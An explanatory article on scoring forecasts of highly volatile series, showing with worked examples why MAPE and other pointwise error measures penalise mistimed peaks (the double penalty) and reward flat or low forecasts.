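# Scoring forecasts of highly volatile series: why MAPE and other pointwise errors mislead, and what to use instead

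## What MAPE measures, and what makes a series highly volatile

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) measures forecast accuracy by taking the gap between forecast and outcome at each time point as a percentage of the outcome, then averaging the percentages. Retailers use it for sales and utilities for electricity demand. It works well on series that stay far from zero and change slowly, but it can mislead on series that swing sharply. A forecast with a peak of the right size, but an hour late, can score worse than a forecast with no peak, because the misplaced peak produces two large errors instead of one (the "double penalty"). Haben, Ward and colleagues (2014) first described this problem for household electricity use in *A new error measure for forecasts of household-level, high resolution electrical energy consumption*, where they note that meteorologists have long understood it.

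### Terms

The *actual*, written $y_t$, is the value that the series turned out to have at time point $t$. A *point forecast*, $f_t$, is a single predicted number for that time point, without a statement of uncertainty. The *error* is the difference

$$e_t = y_t - f_t,$$

so a forecast that is too high has a negative error. Plenty of forecasters use the opposite sign. The textbook chapter *Error measures*, for instance, subtracts the actual from the forecast so that over-forecasts come out positive. The choice has no effect on the measures below, all of which drop the sign.

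The *forecast horizon* is how far ahead a forecast extends. A forecast issued at midnight for each of the next 24 hours has a horizon of 24 hours. An *extremum* is a local peak or trough, meaning a value higher than both its neighbours or lower than both. If the forecast peak is at six o'clock and the real peak is at five, the *timing error* is one hour. Because the forecast peak is late, this error is also a *lag*.

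Two simple forecasts serve as baselines for more complex ones. A *flat forecast* has the same value at every time point; Haben and colleagues built theirs from a household's average use over the previous seven days. A *persistence forecast*, also called a naïve forecast, repeats the last observed value. It is a flat line if the forecaster issues it once for the whole horizon, and a copy of the actual series, one step late, if the forecaster renews it at every step. Persistence can be hard to beat. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, point out that it is in theory the best forecast for a random walk, where each value equals the last one plus unpredictable noise.

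### The standard error measures

The plainest summary of a set of $n$ errors is their average size, the mean absolute error (MAE):

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}|e_t|$$

The root mean square error (RMSE) gives large errors more weight by squaring them before averaging. The square root then brings the result back to the units of the series:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}e_t^2}$$

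*Error measures* illustrates the difference with monthly demand that alternates between 10 and 12 and a forecast that is always 11. Every error has size 1, so the MAE and RMSE both equal 1. If a single 10 becomes 20, the MAE rises to 1.8 and the RMSE to 3. The RMSE's extra sensitivity is useful if the 20 was an event worth anticipating, but not if it was a typing mistake.

Both measures are in the units of the series, so they are hard to interpret without knowing its scale. An MAE of 15 is excellent for a product that sells 2,000 a month but poor for one that sells 30. Averaging such errors over many products mostly measures performance on the biggest sellers. Despite this, Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, describe an early-1980s survey of 145 forecasting experts in which practitioners chose RMSE more often than any other measure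 for comparing methods across series.

MAPE removes the units by dividing each error by the actual at the same time point:

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left|\frac{e_t}{y_t}\right|$$

According to Hewamalage and colleagues, percentage measures came from inventory work on products with high volumes and no periods without sales. They are appealing there because "we were off by 8 percent on average" is easy to understand, and errors for products as different as bolts and tractors can be compared. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, found that most textbooks recommended MAPE, and it was the primary measure in the M-competition of 1982, a large contest between forecasting methods. MAPE has since spread to series where it makes little sense. Hewamalage and colleagues report that they regularly come across machine-learning papers that apply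 it to series with values between −1 and 1, apparently because the researchers take it for a generic time-series measure.

The weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE, or wMAPE) keeps the percentage but divides only once, after summing:

$$\text{WAPE} = 100\cdot\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n}|e_t|}{\sum_{t=1}^{n}|y_t|}$$

This is the MAE divided by the average size of the actuals. It is also an average of the percentage errors used in MAPE, weighted by the actuals, because multiplying each $|e_t|/|y_t|$ by $|y_t|$ cancels the denominator. It was designed to avoid dividing by individual values that might be zero, and it is undefined only if every actual is zero.

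The symmetric MAPE (sMAPE) answers a different complaint. A forecast of 10 for an actual of 8 has a percentage error of 25 percent, but a forecast of 8 for an actual of 10 has one of only 20 percent, although both are off by 2. Dividing by the average of forecast and actual makes the two cases equal, at about 22 percent:

$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{|e_t|}{(|y_t|+|f_t|)/2}$$

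Symmetric MAPE still penalizes a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount. For an actual of 10, a forecast of 9 gives an error of 10.5 percent and a forecast of 11 gives 9.5 percent, while MAPE gives 10 percent for both. When the actual is zero, any forecast above zero scores exactly 200 percent, however close it was.

Hyndman and Koehler proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) to get rid of percentages altogether. Its yardstick is the average step-to-step change in the past values $x_1,\dots,x_T$ on which the forecaster built the forecast. That average is the MAE which a persistence forecast, renewed at every step, would have had in the past:

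$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE}}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}|x_i-x_{i-1}|}$$

A MASE below 1 means that the forecast had smaller errors on average than one-step persistence had on the training data. A value above 1 doesn't necessarily mean the forecast is poor, since it may reach many steps ahead while the denominator uses only one-step errors. *Error measures* cites a comparison in which competitive methods had a MASE of 1.38 on monthly data and 2.28 on yearly data. When a series jumps up and down at every step, persistence has large errors, so the denominator is large and a mediocre forecast gets a misleadingly low MASE.

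### Known limits of MAPE

MAPE is undefined if even one actual value is zero, and series with zeros are not unusual. Two of the three real series that Hyndman and Koehler used as examples contained them: monthly returns on Walt Disney shares and monthly sales of a lubricant sold in large containers. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) compares Google's forecasting model TimesFM-3 with classical methods on eight kinds of simulated series. Every intermittent series in the study (one with stretches of no demand) contained at least one zero, so MAPE could not be computed for any of them. The other error measures disagreed most on this kind of series. Some software skips the time points where the actual value is zero, so forecasts of 100 and 1,000 for a day without sales both add nothing to the measured error.

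Small actuals distort MAPE almost as much as zeros do. Suppose a shop sells 20 units on Monday and 80 on Tuesday, after forecasting 30 and 50. The errors are 10 and 30 units, or 50 and 37.5 percent, so the smaller error contributes more to the MAPE of 43.75 percent. WAPE divides the total error of 40 units by the total sales of 100 to get 40 percent, and three quarters of that comes from Tuesday. MAPE is an average of absolute errors in which each error has the weight $1/|y_t|$, so it weights errors at troughs more heavily than errors at peaks. This is a drawback when the peaks are the reason for forecasting. Hewamalage and colleagues therefore recommend WAPE and its relatives for seasonal series, though they add that one extreme actual can inflate WAPE's denominator and make all the other errors on that series look negligible.

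The choice of error measure can change which method ranks first. On one kind of series in *Foundation or Formula?*, the best method under MAPE was one that repeats the value from the previous season. Under MASE, the best method at every series length from 48 observations up was AutoARIMA, a classical statistical method that came third under MAPE.

The six measures are *pointwise*, meaning that they compare the forecast for time $t$ only with the actual for time $t$. Shuffling the hours of a day, while keeping each forecast with its actual, does not change the MAE, RMSE, MAPE, WAPE or sMAPE. It does not change the MASE either, because its denominator is computed from past data. Since these scores ignore the order of the hours, a one-hour delay can get the same score as a twelve-hour delay. Some measures do take neighbouring hours into account, but they are less standard.

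### What "highly volatile" means here

A series is *highly volatile* here if its swings are large compared with its usual level and follow each other quickly. Electricity use in a single home is the best-studied case. National demand is fairly smooth because it adds up millions of consumers whose individual deviations mostly cancel. In *Why developing household level energy forecasts is difficult*, Stephen Haben contrasts national demand with that of an imaginary person living alone. This person gets up at seven, takes an electric shower, cooks breakfast and leaves, then comes home at about five, plugs in the car and makes dinner while the heating comes on. Their electricity use is low apart from a morning bump and a tall evening peak. On one unpredictable day each week, the alarm fails and the whole pattern shifts an hour later.

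Real households vary a good deal. Haben and colleagues worked with ten weeks of half-hourly readings from three British homes, taken from a smart-meter trial that the energy company Scottish and Southern Energy ran:

| Household | Average daily use | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.51 kWh | one or two peaks, at regular times each day |
| B | 9.89 kWh | smaller, irregular peaks above a steady background |
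| C | 18.12 kWh | large, irregular peaks and periods of low use |

Household A shows that a volatile series can still be predictable. Its use is concentrated in sharp peaks, but they arrive on schedule, and Haben and colleagues expected to forecast them fairly well. Household C is harder to forecast. For homes in general, *Permutation-Based Residential Short-term Load Forecasting* warns that pointwise scoring may give double-digit percentage errors, partly because some peaks are forecast at the right height but slightly late.

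Other series behave the same way. The solar wind, the stream of charged particles from the Sun, often blows at 300 to 400 kilometres per second near the Earth, and a fast stream can nearly double that speed within a day or two. Demand for spare parts or bulk goods, like the lubricant in Hyndman and Koehler's example, may be zero for weeks until a single big order arrives. In all of these series, a forecaster may get the size of the next swing about right but its timing wrong.

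In finance, *volatility* has the narrower meaning of the standard deviation of an asset's returns, that is, of its relative price changes, usually scaled up to a year. A share whose daily returns have a standard deviation of 2 percent has an annual volatility of about 32 percent (2 times the square root of 252 trading days), which is high. But a persistence forecast of its price, renewed daily, would have a MAPE of roughly 1.6 percent if the returns follow a normal distribution. The price is therefore volatile to a trader but not highly volatile in the sense used here. The share's returns, however, hover around zero and often change sign, which makes MAPE useless for them.

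### A running example

Ten hourly actuals are enough to show most of what can go wrong. The series is 10 in every hour except hour 4, when it jumps to 100. Three forecasts compete:

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Actual** | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Late** | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
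| **Low** | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Mean** | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 |

The Late forecast has the peak at its true height but one hour late. Low and Mean are flat forecasts. Low stays at the usual level, and Mean stays at 19, the average of the ten actual values.

The table doesn't show when each forecast was made, which determines whether Late is useful. A persistence forecast updated every hour would produce the same row if the hour before the table was also at 10. Its 100 at hour 5 would then only repeat a peak that had already passed, which would help nobody. We therefore assume that all three forecasts were made before hour 1, with a horizon of ten hours.

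The operator of a home battery has to prepare for the peak, and should charge the battery while demand is low and discharge it when demand is high. Haben argues that a forecast peak of the right size at slightly the wrong time is still useful for this, because it gives notice that a peak is coming, while a flat forecast gives the operator nothing to plan with. He also warns that a battery that charges during the real peak makes that peak worse. An operator using Late would make the peak worse by charging through hour 4 to be full for hour 5. One who filled the battery by hour 3 and let it discharge as soon as demand rose would be ready. With Low or Mean, neither operator would have a reason to charge.

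## Why a peak forecast one step late scores worse than no peak

In the running example, the Late forecast is exactly right in eight of the ten hours. Its two errors come at hour 4, when demand really peaks, and at hour 5, where Late has its peak:

| Hour | Actual | Late | Error | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 90% |
| 5 | 10 | 100 | −90 | 900% |

Late is off by 90 units twice, when it misses the peak at hour 4 and when it forecasts a false one at hour 5. MAPE divides the first error by the actual value of 100 and the second by 10, so the false peak adds ten times as much to the score as the missed peak. The two errors are 90 and 900 percent, which average to a MAPE of 99 percent over the ten hours. Low also misses the peak, but that 90 percent error is its only one, so its MAPE is 9 percent. Mean is off by 81 at the peak and by 9 in every other hour, when the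 actual value is 10. Each of those smaller errors therefore counts as 90 percent, and Mean's MAPE is 89.1 percent.

These are the scores on all six measures:

| Measure | Late | Low | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 99% | 9% | 89.1% |
| sMAPE | 32.7% | 16.4% | 69.5% |
| WAPE | 94.7% | 47.4% | 85.3% |
| MAE | 18 | 9 | 16.2 |
| RMSE | 40.2 | 28.5 | 27 |
| MASE | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

MASE needs past data, which the example doesn't include, so the last row assumes that earlier hours looked like these, with one such peak every ten hours. The series then moves by 90 twice in ten steps, an average of 18 per step.

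Low has the smallest error on every measure except RMSE, where Mean's is slightly smaller. Late has the largest error on every measure except sMAPE, where Mean's is larger because its forecast is nearly double the actual value in nine hours out of ten. None of Late's scores would change if its peak were at hour 10 instead of hour 5.

### What a misplaced peak costs

A tenfold peak exaggerates the problem under MAPE, but it also occurs with smaller peaks. Suppose a series stays at a base level $b$ except for one peak of $rb$. A forecast without the peak has a single error of $(r-1)b$. A forecast with the peak in the wrong place has that error twice, so its MAE is twice as large, whatever the value of $r$. WAPE and MASE also double, because each is the MAE divided by a number that is the same for every forecast of the series. The sMAPE doubles because it divides both errors by the same average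 of forecast and actual. The RMSE rises by a factor of only $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41), because it is the square root of the mean squared error, which doubles.

MAPE divides the two errors by different actuals. For the forecast with the misplaced peak, the percentage errors (written as fractions) add up to

$$\underbrace{\frac{(r-1)b}{rb}}_{\text{missed peak}}+\underbrace{\frac{(r-1)b}{b}}_{\text{false peak}}=\frac{r-1}{r}\,(r+1).$$

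The forecast without a peak has only the missed-peak term, $(r-1)/r$. Misplacing the peak therefore produces $r+1$ times as much error as leaving it out. With $r=10$ the factor is 11, which is the ratio of 99 to 9 in the example. A fast stream in the solar wind nearly doubles the wind's speed, so the factor there would be about 3. As the peak gets taller, the false-peak term grows without limit, while the missed-peak term stays below 100 percent.

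Under MAPE, a forecaster who predicts peaks has to get their timing right almost every time. Haben's imaginary commuter has a day that runs an hour late once a week, so a forecast of the usual pattern is very accurate on four weekdays but scores terribly on the fifth. With the numbers of the running example, that forecast would have a MAPE of 0 on four days and 99 percent on the fifth, or 19.8 percent on average. Low would win with 9 percent every day. Under the MAE, the forecast of the usual pattern would win, with an average of 3.6 against 9 for Low. In general, a forecast with a peak loses to one without under MAPE if the timing is wrong on more than one day in $r+1$, which is one day in eleven here, while under the MAE it loses only if the timing is wrong on more than half the days.

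Under MAPE, a deep dip forecast one step late scores only slightly worse than no dip. Suppose the series is 100 in every hour except hour 4, when it falls to 10, and the forecast has the same dip at hour 5. The errors are again 90 units each, but the larger percentage error is now at the real dip, with 900 percent at hour 4, where the actual is 10, and 90 percent at hour 5. The late forecast has a MAPE of 99 percent, as before, while a flat forecast of 100 has 90 percent, so the late forecast's MAPE is 1.1 times as large. For a dip to $1/r$ of the base level, this ratio is $(r+1)/r$, which gets closer to 1 as the dip deepens. Under the MAE, the ratio is still 2.

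MAPE thus has two separate problems with volatile series. The first is that its denominator inflates errors wherever the actual value is small. Changing to WAPE or MASE solves this, and the factor of 11 for a late peak falls to 2. The second problem, the double penalty, remains because WAPE and MASE still compare the forecast for each hour only with the actual value for that hour. For a single series, they always rank forecasts in the same order as MAE.

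### The denominator problem in a forecasting study

*Foundation or Formula?* simulates 7,200 series from nine artificial processes over a horizon of 12 steps. In the process that imitates intermittent demand, an order arrives at each step with a probability of 0.3, so about 70 percent of the values are zero. MAPE cannot be used for that process because it divides by the actual values.

On strongly seasonal series, AutoARIMA ranks third under MAPE but first under MASE at all but the shortest series length. The study also attributes this change to MAPE's uneven treatment of over- and under-forecasts. But the MAPE figures are averages over four series lengths, while the MASE figures are for each length separately, and AutoARIMA did badly on the shortest series, which had only 24 observations. Averaged over the same four lengths, its MASE is 1.27, against 1.23 for TimesFM-3 and 1.03 for repeating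 last season. That is the same order as under MAPE, so the change in rank seems to come from the averaging, not the measure. Of the eight processes with both measures, only one has a different winner once the averaging is the same, and the leading methods there are within about 2 percent of each other.

MASE, unlike MAPE, can be computed on the intermittent series, but it isn't very useful there. A forecast of zero at every step had the lowest MASE at every series length, between 0.67 and 0.72, slightly ahead of TimesFM-3, even though a shop that ordered stock using that forecast would have nothing to sell.

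The study does not test the timing problem. None of its forecasts is a delayed copy of the actuals. In the intermittent process, an order is equally likely at every step, whatever happened before, so forecasting an order one step late is no better a guess than forecasting it ten steps late.

### How late is too late

A peak that lasts one hour is an extreme case, because a delay of a single hour moves the forecast peak completely off the real one. With a smooth wave, the error grows gradually. Let the actuals follow $A\cos\theta$, where $A$ is the height of the wave above its average level and $\theta$ runs through 360 degrees in each cycle. The forecast is a perfect copy that lags by an angle $\varphi$. Over a full cycle its mean squared error (the RMSE before taking the square root) is

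$$\frac{A^2}{2}+\frac{A^2}{2}-A^2\cos\varphi=A^2(1-\cos\varphi).$$

The first two terms are the average squares of the two waves, and the third is the average of twice their product. A flat line at the average level has a mean squared error of $A^2/2$. The copy does worse than the flat line when $\cos\varphi$ is less than ½, which means a lag of more than 60 degrees, or four hours for a daily pattern. At a lag of twelve hours, the copy peaks when the real series is at its lowest, and its mean squared error is four times that of the flat line.

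The MAE has the same limit. Subtracting one wave from the other leaves a wave of height $2A\sin(\varphi/2)$, while the errors of the flat line form a wave of height $A$. At 60 degrees the two heights are equal, so both forecasts have the same MAE.

Since the limit is a fraction of the cycle, the same delay does more damage to fast swings than to slow ones. This is the effect of being one hour late on waves of different lengths:

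| Length of cycle | 24 h | 12 h | 6 h | 4 h | 2 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, relative to a flat line | 7% | 27% | 100% | 200% | 400% |

A household's demand combines a slow daily cycle with sharp peaks. If a forecast has the right shape but runs an hour late, most of the error comes from the peaks and little from the daily cycle.

Martin Goeber and Clive Wilson of the UK's Met Office used a similar mixture in *Why, when a model resolution is improved, do the forecasts often verify worse?* They combined a long wave, representing a large weather system, with a short pulse, representing a front inside it. When they shifted the forecasts by more than about a fifth of the pulse's wavelength, a forecast of the long wave alone had a lower RMSE than a forecast with both, even though its long wave was displaced by the same amount.

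Steep edges lower the limit further under the RMSE. Goeber and Wilson also considered a block of rain covering half of the area and compared a displaced copy with a forecast of half the amount everywhere. The copy had the lower RMSE only if it overlapped more than three quarters of the real block. In a series that is on for half the day and off for the other half, the delay would have to be less than three hours, compared with four for the smooth wave.

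Whether a late forecast of an isolated peak scores better than a forecast without the peak depends on how long the peak lasts relative to the delay. Suppose that a flat-topped peak lasts $w$ hours and the forecast places it $s$ hours late, with $s$ no greater than $w$. The late forecast is wrong for $2s$ hours, $s$ at the start of the real peak and $s$ after its end, while a forecast without the peak is wrong for $w$ hours. Under MAE, the late forecast therefore scores better if the delay is less than half the length of the peak. Under MAPE the condition is $s(r+1)<w$, where $r$ is the ratio of the peak to the base level, which is much stricter. A peak of ten times the base level would have to last more than eleven hours for a forecast one hour late to beat a forecast without it. Once the delay is as long as the peak, the double penalty applies in full and further delay doesn't change the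 score.

For squared errors, there is a simple way to check a real series. If a forecast has the same mean and standard deviation $\sigma$ as the actuals, and its correlation with them is $\rho$, then

$$\text{mean squared error}=2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

A flat line at the mean of the actuals has a mean squared error of $\sigma^2$, so the forecast needs a correlation above ½ to do better. (For a wave and its delayed copy, the correlation is $\cos\varphi$, which gives the limit of 60 degrees again.) The user guide of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF, 2015) contains the same rule, that a forecast with a correlation of 50 percent has the same error as the long-run average for the season. With no correlation, a forecast with realistic swings has an RMSE 41 percent above that of the average. In the running example, Late's correlation with the actuals is −0.11, so its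 RMSE is even higher, at 49 percent above Mean's.

When the forecast is a delayed copy of the series, $\rho$ is the series' correlation with its own values that many steps earlier, called its autocorrelation. Anyone with enough past data can compute it. If the autocorrelation at two steps is 0.3, a forecast that is perfect except for arriving two steps late will have a higher RMSE than a flat line at the mean. A persistence forecast renewed at every step is a delayed copy, so it scores well on a random walk, where neighbouring values are close together, and badly on a series of short spikes.

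There is no equally simple rule for probability forecasts yet. *A dataset of one-dimensional idealized probabilistic fields* (2026) compares shifted probability forecasts with one that omits the event, and calls for more research into what determines how large the shift must be before the forecast that omits the event scores better.

### Where the term comes from

Meteorologists encountered the double penalty when their models became more detailed. A coarse model spreads rain thinly over a wide area, while a fine one produces distinct storms with realistic intensity but puts some of them in the wrong place. Bougeault (2003), in *The WGNE survey of verification methods for numerical prediction of weather elements*, reported that the fine models often had the larger RMSE for this reason. Forecasters still agreed that these models were very useful, because they showed that important weather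 might occur in the area. By then "double penalty" was already the general name for the problem, and it covered errors in timing as well as location.

It is not clear who came up with the name. Bougeault refers readers to a 1983 article by Anthes and a 2002 article by Mass and colleagues. Others cite *Distortion Representation of Forecast Errors* (Hoffman and colleagues, 1995), which splits a forecast's error into three parts. Hoffman and colleagues first moved the forecast to where it best fitted the observed weather and counted the improvement as displacement error. They counted the improvement from changing the forecast's amplitude as amplitude error, and whatever remained was the residual. A follow-up report for NASA with the same title explains that the displacement may differ from place to place but has to vary slowly and smoothly. In the running example, Late's error is all displacement,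 since moving the forecast one hour earlier removes all of it.

Du and colleagues (2000) applied the method to a set of rainfall forecasts and found that displacement and amplitude errors together accounted for most of the total error. In a case study by Mass and colleagues, a model with a grid spacing of 4 kilometres produced more realistic weather structures than a coarser one, but the standard scores did not show this because the forecast was slightly mistimed. *Verification of temporal variations in mesoscale numerical wind forecasts* examines the problem in time series of wind at individual weather stations in southern New Mexico. It compares two versions of a model over a year, with grid spacings of 30 and 3.3 kilometres, using measures that allow for increasingly large timing errors.

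The double penalty also affects yes-or-no forecasts, where its two parts are a miss and a false alarm. Goeber and Wilson give an example with nine grid boxes and heavy rain in one of them. A detailed forecast that puts the rain in a neighbouring box has one miss and one false alarm. A smooth forecast spreads the same amount of rain over four boxes, including the right one. If any rain above 1 millimetre counts, the smooth forecast has one hit and three false alarms, and scores better on the equitable threat score, a common measure for rain forecasts (0.16 against −0.06). If only rain above 4 millimetres counts, the smooth forecast has one miss and no false alarms, because it contains no heavy rain. Goeber and Wilson conclude that which forecast is better depends on the user. Someone who needs a warning of heavy rain may be reasonably happy with the misplaced storm and have no use for the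 smooth forecast.

The problem still matters in practice at ECMWF, which is moving its global model towards grid spacings of about a kilometre. In *Verifying high-resolution forecasts*, Haiden and Lledó (2023) give an example in which a forecast that misplaces a feature has twice the mean absolute error of a forecast with no feature, the same ratio as for Late and Low. They add that anyone issuing a warning would also look at the forecast for neighbouring points instead of taking each value literally.

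The term "double penalty" has recently acquired a second meaning. Antonio (2026), in *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error*, uses it for any score that a forecaster can improve by making the forecast smoother than reality. This matters more now that developers train weather models by minimizing an error measure. Subich and colleagues argue in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) that the double penalty used to be a nuisance in evaluation, but now makes the forecasts of models trained on mean squared error unrealistically smooth.

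Haben and colleagues brought the idea to electricity forecasting in their household study. Haben has since written that few people, even researchers in the field, know about it. He reports that in a comparison of hundreds of smart meters, a flat forecast scored better than a more realistic, spiky one for 35 percent of households.

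## Which forecasts MAPE and other pointwise errors reward

When a flat forecast scores better than a spiky one, the score may be right. Suppose the forecaster in the running example knows that demand will jump to 100 in exactly one of the ten hours, but has no idea which. Putting the peak in any particular hour is then a guess with a one-in-ten chance of success. The table compares such a guess with the two flat forecasts, averaged over the ten possible positions of the real peak:

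| Forecast | MAE | MAPE | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak at a guessed hour | 16.2 | 89.1% | 1,458 |
| Low (always 10) | 9 | 9% | 810 |
| Mean (always 19) | 16.2 | 89.1% | 729 |

On average, the guess never does better than either flat forecast. Mean is the average of the ten possible guesses, and averaging forecasts cannot raise the expected value of these three measures. Here, it halves the expected squared error. A forecaster who cannot tell the hours apart has no reason to forecast different values for them, so a flat line accurately reflects their ignorance about timing.

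As before, the best flat line depends on the measure: Mean under squared error, Low under the other two.

### The best point forecast under each measure

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, considers a forecaster who has a probability for every possible outcome but may report only one number. The best number is the one with the smallest expected error, which is the average error over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Two forecasters who agree on all the probabilities should therefore report different numbers if their forecasts will be scored with different measures. Kolassa (2020), in *Why the "best" point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*, makes the same point in a commentary on a large forecasting competition.

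Under squared error, the best forecast is the mean of the possible outcomes. Under absolute error, it is the median, the value that the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. If the forecast is below the median, raising it slightly is more likely to move it towards the outcome than away from it, so the expected error falls. If the forecast is above the median, lowering it slightly reduces the expected error for the same reason.

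MAPE is an absolute error with weights. If $f$ is the forecast and $g(y)$ is the probability density of the outcome $y$, the expected percentage error (as a fraction) is

$$\int\frac{|y-f|}{y}\,g(y)\,dy=\int|y-f|\,\frac{g(y)}{y}\,dy.$$

The right-hand side is an expected absolute error in which each outcome is weighted in proportion to $g(y)/y$ instead of $g(y)$. The best forecast is therefore the median of this reweighted distribution. Because the reweighting gives small outcomes more weight, this median is lower than the ordinary one unless there is almost no uncertainty.

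These rules have drastic consequences for peaks. Let demand in a given hour be 100 with probability $p$ and 10 otherwise. The mean is $10+90p$, so under squared error the best forecast rises steadily with the probability of a peak. For the absolute error, consider a forecast somewhere between 10 and 100. Raising it by one unit adds 1 to the error if no peak comes and removes 1 if the peak does come, so the expected error changes by

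$$(1-p)-p=1-2p.$$

This is the same at every level between 10 and 100, so the best forecast is always at one end. It is 100 if $p$ is above ½ and 10 if $p$ is below ½. Under MAPE, one extra unit costs $1/10$ without a peak and saves only $1/100$ with one. Raising the forecast helps only if

$$\frac{p}{100}>\frac{1-p}{10},\qquad\text{that is, if}\quad p>\frac{10}{11}.$$

Under MAPE, forecasting a peak of $r$ times the base level is best only if the peak's probability exceeds $r/(r+1)$. This is the break-even rate from the example of Haben's commuter, applied to a single hour. If the base level is 10 and the peak is 100, the best forecast under MAPE is 10 even when the forecaster is 90 percent sure of a peak. Its expected error is 81 percent, against 90 percent for a forecast of 100. For dips the bias is reversed, and MAPE favors forecasting them even when they are unlikely. If demand is normally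 100 and occasionally falls to 10, the dip is the better forecast under MAPE once its probability exceeds one in eleven.

Suppose now that the forecaster has a fair idea of the timing and gives the peak a 60 percent chance of coming at hour 4, with 20 percent each for hours 3 and 5. The best forecasts are:

| Hour | 3 | 4 | 5 | Any other hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the peak | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
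| Best under squared error | 28 | 64 | 28 | 10 |
| Best under MAE | 10 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Best under MAPE | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Squared error favours a low, wide hump, with values such as 28 and 64 that demand will never take. The hump has the right total, because the hourly means add up to the mean of the total. The MAE favours a full-sized peak, but would favour a flat line if the chance of a peak at hour 4 were 40 percent. MAPE favours the flat line in both cases.

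### Skewed outcomes

Real demand takes more than two values. A common model for quantities that are usually low and occasionally very high is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the outcome follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Its median is $e^{\mu}$ and its mean is $e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}$. To find the best forecast under MAPE, divide the density by $y$ and complete the square:

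$$\frac{g(y)}{y}\;\propto\;\frac{1}{y}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\ln y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}-\ln y\right)\;\propto\;\frac{1}{y}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\ln y-(\mu-\sigma^2))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This is another lognormal density, with $\mu-\sigma^2$ in place of $\mu$, so its median is $e^{\mu-\sigma^2}$. With $\mu=0$ the three best forecasts are:

| $\sigma$ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (squared error) | 1.01 | 1.13 | 1.65 | 3.08 |
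| Median (MAE) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best under MAPE | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Chance that the outcome is above the MAPE forecast | 54% | 69% | 84% | 93% |

The choice of measure hardly matters for a calm series. At $\sigma=1$, however, the mean is 4.5 times the best forecast under MAPE, and that forecast will be too low five times out of six. *What Is the Best Point Forecast?* (Rostami-Tabar, 2026) plots the three forecasts against a spiky lognormal series as flat lines at about 4.5, 2.5 and 1. Each is correct for a different measure, and they differ even though the forecaster knows exactly how the data arise.

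Other skewed distributions behave similarly. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) gives the example of a gamma distribution with a mean of 2 and a median of 1.68, for which the best forecast under MAPE is 0.69. If the sales of two products independently follow this distribution, the best MAPE forecast for their combined sales is 2.67, almost twice the sum of the separate forecasts. Adding up forecasts that are each ideal under MAPE therefore gives a total that is much too low, even by MAPE's own standard.

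Companies that choose a forecasting method by its MAPE are exposed to this bias. In three surveys between 1995 and 2007 that Gneiting cites, 44 to 52 percent of respondents in business used percentage errors. Tofallis warns in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy* that choosing by MAPE systematically selects methods whose predictions are too low, and proposes using the logarithm of the ratio of forecast to actual instead. If the score is the square of that logarithm, forecasts of twice and half the actual value score the same, and the best forecast for a lognormal outcome is the median. But this is still a pointwise error. In the example with two values, its best forecast is $10^{1+p}$, which is 12.6 if the peak has a 10 percent chance, so an uncertain peak again disappears from the forecast.

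Software that skips zero actuals can reverse the bias, because the best strategy is then to forecast as if a sale were certain, even for a product that sells on three days in ten. Kolassa (2023), in *How We Deal with Zero Actuals Has a Huge Impact*, treats the handling of zeros as a choice that changes both the MAPE and the optimal forecast.

### A simulation with an informed forecaster

Gneiting tests the effect on a simulated asset whose daily value is highly volatile, with a long-run average of 1. A "statistician" knows the process behind the data and always forecasts the true mean for the next day. An "optimist" always forecasts 5 and a "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. Over 100,000 days they had these average errors:

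| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 25.8 million % |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 139.6 million % |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 1.4 million % |

The pessimist knows nothing about any particular day but still beats the statistician on absolute and percentage error. The optimist wins if the errors are divided by the forecast instead of the actual value.

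But the statistician reported the mean, which is the right forecast only for squared error. Gneiting adds a fourth forecaster who has the same knowledge but adapts the forecast to the measure. For absolute error, this forecaster reports the median, which is 0.455 times the statistician's figure, and has an average error of 0.86, better than the pessimist's 0.96. Knowing the process still helps under the MAE, provided the forecaster also knows which measure will apply.

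The simulated values can come so close to zero that the forecast with the best expected MAPE is as near to zero as possible every day, whatever the forecaster knows. The adapted forecast is one ten-billionth, and its average percentage error is 100 percent. If the actual values are all positive, forecasting zero every day gives a MAPE of exactly 100 percent, so any forecast with a higher MAPE scores worse than that.

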